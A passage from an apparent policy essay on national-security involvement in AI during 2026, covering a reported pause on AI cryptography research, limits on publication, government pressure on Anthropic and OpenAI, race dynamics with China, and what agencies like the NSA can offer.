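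Officials do have reason to worry about spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb. But Fuchs was a British citizen and had passed security checks, so a citizenship rule that admitted allies would not have excluded him. Limiting who can see a particular secret is probably more effective than limiting who can work in a whole field.

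### Limits on publication

A ban on publishing a discovery works only until somebody else makes the same discovery. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's similar view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making such discoveries.

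The history of cryptography is more mixed. In 1974 researchers at IBM knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept it secret after talks with the NSA. Academics did not publish the method until about 1990. In 1973 a mathematician at GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, invented a form of encryption that researchers in the United States published independently four years later. Both secrets eventually came out, but even a few years would be long enough to replace much of the world's weak encryption.

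AI will probably shorten these delays. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that others with similar models could too. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. If most important systems do the same, a year of secrecy about methods could prevent real harm, whereas a permanent ban would mostly burden the people looking for the next flaw. The restrictions have not covered everything, since Anthropic recently published separate papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards.

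OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" and that government officials were right to decide who sees research on it and when. The distinction is reasonable because a method for breaking encryption can do damage as soon as it is public. Most AI safety research does not carry this danger, so a rule written for code-breaking would be a poor model for it.

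### Pressure on companies

A company that depends on officials for contracts, licences and permission to release its models has reasons to agree with them. It may drop research they dislike or keep quiet about risks they would rather not discuss. This influence is hard to detect because officials don't need to issue an order. The reported cryptography pause followed a request. It also came after the June order and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, so the companies knew what refusing could lead to.

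The companies' joint statement still included Goldwasser's argument against slowing research, even though they consulted the government closely on what to disclose while preparing it. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major companies and independent experts insisted that research controls would harm national security. Altman's comments suggest that companies may also have agreed to pause because they thought it sensible.

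Staff and outside researchers have less protection than the companies. A large company can hire lawyers and call a senator, but a cryptographer whose project stops after a private request has no decision to appeal.

### Racing

If officials see a rival country as the main threat, any delay seems to help that country. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. When the winner stands to gain more, each side is harder to restrain, and a country that is falling behind could be tempted to attack the leader's data centres. The NSA denied that it had slowed anyone down and said its help would let companies develop AI "at full speed with confidence".

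Security officials mostly slowed American companies down in 2026. They took two Anthropic models offline, delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 and reportedly stopped work on code-breaking. This is the strongest recent evidence against the idea that treating AI as a security matter always speeds up a race. When officials saw the technology itself as a danger, they acted as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would predict.

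The same events also show how the pressure to race could return. One of Reuters' sources complained that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. If China is 90 days behind, that is about two-thirds of the American lead. This comparison holds only if the overall gap applies to cryptography and Chinese laboratories kept working on it, and there is no public evidence for either. But an official who accepted the comparison would struggle to justify another month's delay.

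### What security agencies can offer

Money is easier to get for national defence than for civilian regulation. Congress funded the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, though few members knew its purpose. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has $10 million a year. The NSA already has tens of thousands of people at its headquarters in Maryland, and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency able to test the best models properly. But agencies spend money on their own missions. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so its interest in a new attack on encryption is partly offensive.

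Speed is the benefit with the clearest evidence from 2026. The June order took effect within hours. The encryption warning came out within months of the first private talks, whereas the cyber incident reporting law Congress passed in 2022 had still not taken effect. Officials with clearances can also discuss a flaw before it is safe to tell the public. But quick decisions leave less time to find mistakes, and the June order cut off American customers whom the government had not meant to restrict.

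**Secure facilities** matter because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. Companies are used to defending themselves against criminals, but few can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. The NSA, which knows these services' methods better than any company does, says they are "actively targeting" the companies' technology and staff. However, Anthropic's Mythos found vulnerabilities even in some of the most secure government networks. Safety researchers would probably benefit from better protection of weights as long as they could still run experiments on the models.

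**Legal power** is currently the hardest of these benefits to get elsewhere. Security laws already let officials classify research, control exports and bar a supplier, whereas no civilian agency can stop the release of a dangerous model. But as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out, drug and aircraft makers routinely report their tests to regulators without anyone declaring an emergency. Congress could give a civilian agency similar authority over AI, with published criteria and a right of appeal, and leave espionage and cryptography to the NSA.
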